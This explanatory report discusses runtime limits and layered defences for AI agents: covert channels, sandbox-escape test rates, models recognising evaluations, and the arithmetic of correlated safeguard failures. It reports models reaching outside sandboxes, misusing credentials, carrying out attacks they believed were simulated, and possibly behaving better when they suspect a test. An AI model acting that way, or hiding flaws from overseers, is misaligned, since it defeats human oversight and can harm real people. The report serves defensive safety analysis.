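| **Faults in the enforcing software** | All of them, especially sandboxes and proxies with a lot of code | Small, well-tested checks, fast updates, and a second boundary that shares no code with the first |
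| **Paths no rule covers** | Command rules, shields with an incomplete model, and caps that count only some payments | Refusing whatever no rule allows, and checking where the effects happen |
| **People or programs with wider authority** | Approval prompts, sandboxes with exceptions, and mandates that a user signs | Fewer components that can grant exceptions, and separate review of each one |
| **Signals nobody meant as a channel** | Sandboxes, egress controls and permission rules | Less sharing with other programs, and no secrets inside the sandbox |

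Runtime limits cannot remove all danger, because an agent must be permitted some actions to be useful, and permitted actions can still do harm. A software agent can make a wrong payment to an approved recipient, and a robot can deliver the wrong medicine even if a safety filter keeps it away from every wall.

Faults in the enforcing software matter more for some safeguards than for others. A spending counter may need only a few lines of code, which people can check completely, as Anderson required. A sandbox that runs ordinary programs needs far more code, so its designers must assume that some faults remain.

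As agents gain new functions, there tend to be more paths that no rule covers. Anthropic expects trouble from the notes and settings that agents keep between sessions, because a hidden instruction saved there loads again each time the agent starts. A rule that checks only new input would miss it. Anthropic expects that developers will need classifiers to check these notes and settings at the start of each session.

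Software, as well as people, can have wider authority. The owner of a tool on a remote server can change it after a customer has approved it, so the approval may no longer cover what the tool does. Anthropic continually reviews the tools in its own directory and advises customers to test other tools with fake data first. In teams of agents, an instruction hidden on a web page can also gain authority if a helper includes it in a report and the main agent trusts that report more than the page itself.

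### The confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson asked how a customer could let someone else's program work on private data and be sure that it passed nothing on. Even if the customer blocked its messages and its access to shared files, the program could still convey information by varying side effects that other programs can observe. Lampson called such signals covert channels because nobody designed them to carry information. A network allowlist does not cover them, since they involve no connection for the list to check.

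Lampson's simplest remedy was total isolation, which bars the confined program from calling any other program. If the program has to share a computer, the customer should be able to fix in advance everything that others can observe about it, even though this makes the computer less efficient. Designers can rarely prove that they have found every covert channel, so they also try to make the channels slow.

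Even a slow covert channel can leak a small secret. At one bit per second, it could reveal a 256-bit key in just over four minutes, but it would need about 250 years to carry a gigabyte of customer records. Keeping credentials outside the sandbox protects them even from channels nobody has discovered.

Covert channels are mainly a concern for strongly isolated agents. An agent that is allowed to send email can put far more information into its messages than it could send through a covert channel.

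### How often current models press on limits

Claude models have become much less likely to exploit a weak sandbox, at least in tests. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2.

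Anthropic's researchers measured a broader behaviour, reaching outside the sandbox, and found higher rates. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test that gives models routine tasks in weakened sandboxes, with something outside the sandbox that would help with the task. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but misused what they found far less often than earlier models did. The lower figures in Help Net Security's article may count only cases where a model used what it found outside, which would explain most of the difference.

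Simple measures, such as explaining the sandbox and its rules to the model, reduced reaching outside the sandbox by up to 96%. However, explaining the rules helps only if the model cooperates, so it is not a runtime envelope.

The scenarios in these tests were deliberately tempting, so the results show whether a model will use an opening but don't show how often it would find one in a well-built sandbox.

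### When the model suspects a test

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. The model may have considered this without believing it, and a model may behave the same way whether or not it believes it is being tested. But the AI evaluator Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model that can deceive and recognise tests could appear harmless in a test and act differently after release.

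Suppose a model behaves well in all of 1,000 test cases. At 95% confidence, its true rate of bad behaviour in such cases is at most 0.3%. Now suppose it suspected a test in 960 of them, and only the other 40 show how it behaves when it expects no check. Zero failures in 40 cases is compatible with a rate of up to about 7%. Even that limit may be too low, because the model may have suspected a test in some of the 40 without writing so.

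Some evidence suggests that these models act differently when they suspect a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema discusses Anthropic's examination of the models' internal activity. Anthropic linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. As cheema fairly complains, Anthropic gives little indication of whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much.

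A small experiment suggests that a model may cheat less when it is told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed models in an environment that tempted them to cheat. Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the first line of the prompt described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the same line, Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with extra safeguards, so the result is relevant to both. But the experiment used one environment and took a few days, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

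The low rates in the weakened sandbox could therefore reflect better training, greater suspicion or both. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which of these explains the better behaviour of newer models. Opus 5.5 scored almost as well as Mythos 5.2 but voiced suspicion less often, which suggests that suspicion is not the whole explanation.

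More realistic tests may be harder for a model to recognise. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a set-up that none of the tested models could reliably tell from real use, though it dates from April and newer models may be better at spotting it. Isolation does not hide a test. In AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, an agent inside a sandbox identified the institute by name and inferred the identity of one of its human operators, despite the researchers' initial countermeasures.

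Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the incident at AISI in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often went ahead in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that the attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

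Engineers can test a limit without involving a model, so a model's suspicion that it is being tested can't affect the result. For example, they can send a proxy 10,000 requests for unlisted addresses and count how many get through. The same approach works for a payment cap or a safety filter on a motor.

Such a test covers only the requests that someone thought to send. Finding unknown paths requires searching for them, and OpenAI now does this by having its own models attack its isolation. If a model reports a flaw, engineers can confirm and repair it regardless of the model's aims. If it reports nothing, that is weaker evidence that the isolation is sound, because a deceptive model could hide a flaw it found.

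### The arithmetic of layers

Anthropic recommends overlapping defences, so that one can catch what another misses. A second layer adds less protection if it tends to fail in the same cases as the first.

Suppose that each of two layers misses 5% of harmful actions. If the misses are independent, both layers miss 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%. If one flaw opens both layers, every action that gets past the first also gets past the second, and together they miss 5%. In general,

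P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first has missed)

If two layers never missed the same harmful action, together they would let none through, which is better than independent layers would do. Real layers usually share some weaknesses, so the middle column below assumes that a common flaw lets 1% of harmful actions past every layer and that each layer's other misses are independent.

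| Layers, each missing 5% | Independent | 1% shared flaw | One flaw opens all |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Two | 0.25% | 1.16% | 5% |
| Three | 0.0125% | 1.01% | 5% |

If the layers share a flaw, the third hardly helps. Finding and repairing the flaw would achieve far more than adding a fourth layer. Likely sources of a shared flaw include an operating system that two layers run on, an administrator who can switch both off, and a language model that acts as both agent and reviewer.

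These percentages are averages over a fixed set of actions. An adversary searching for a way through does not choose actions at random, and it can repeat any action that gets past both layers. Ray similarly points out that a judge's miss rate measured without an attacker does not carry over to attacks that change what the judge reads.

An adversary may also be able to get past the layers one at a time. If each attempt has a 5% chance of getting past a layer, getting past one layer takes 20 attempts on average. If a single attempt has to pass two independent layers at once, the average is 400. But if the adversary can keep its access past the first layer while it works on the second, the average is only 20 + 20 = 40. Detecting and closing the first breach quickly restores much of the lost protection.

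Safeguards that use different information are less likely to fail together. A second reviewer of the same transcript may correct some of the first reviewer's mistakes, but a spending counter or network log records things the transcript may leave out.

### Limits first, or limits among other measures

In its account of its incident, AISI argues that the environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. This supports putting limits first, at least for dangerous tests. Limits make sense when developers cannot be sure how a model will behave, and monitoring is becoming a weaker substitute for them. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many properties that help a monitor catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

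One reason to combine limits with other safeguards is that an agent can do harm through actions it is permitted to take. The agent with access to the payroll program can do harm that no practical limit would stop, so its owner has to rely on the model's training and on someone checking its work. Strict limits also make agents less useful, and limits can fail, as the sandboxes did in 2026. A well-trained model is less likely to look for their flaws. AISI investigated the model's alignment as well as improving its sandboxes.

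The large developers combine the approaches. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour, and explains where each falls short. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument on training, alignment tests, monitoring and sandboxing. It rates severe hidden misalignment that affects a model's behaviour in every situation as "very unlikely", but rates the company's safeguards as only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model did have it. It rates them as "likely" to prevent one if the misalignment is already known or appears only in certain situations.

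Anthropic's case is therefore weakest for a model that is both deceptive and consistently misaligned, where it depends heavily on the claim that such a model is very unlikely to exist. That claim rests partly on alignment tests, and Anthropic's report includes among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. This is a good reason to put runtime limits first for models that could do catastrophic damage. For an office assistant with narrow access, mistakes within its permissions are probably the greater danger, and training and review deserve more of the effort.
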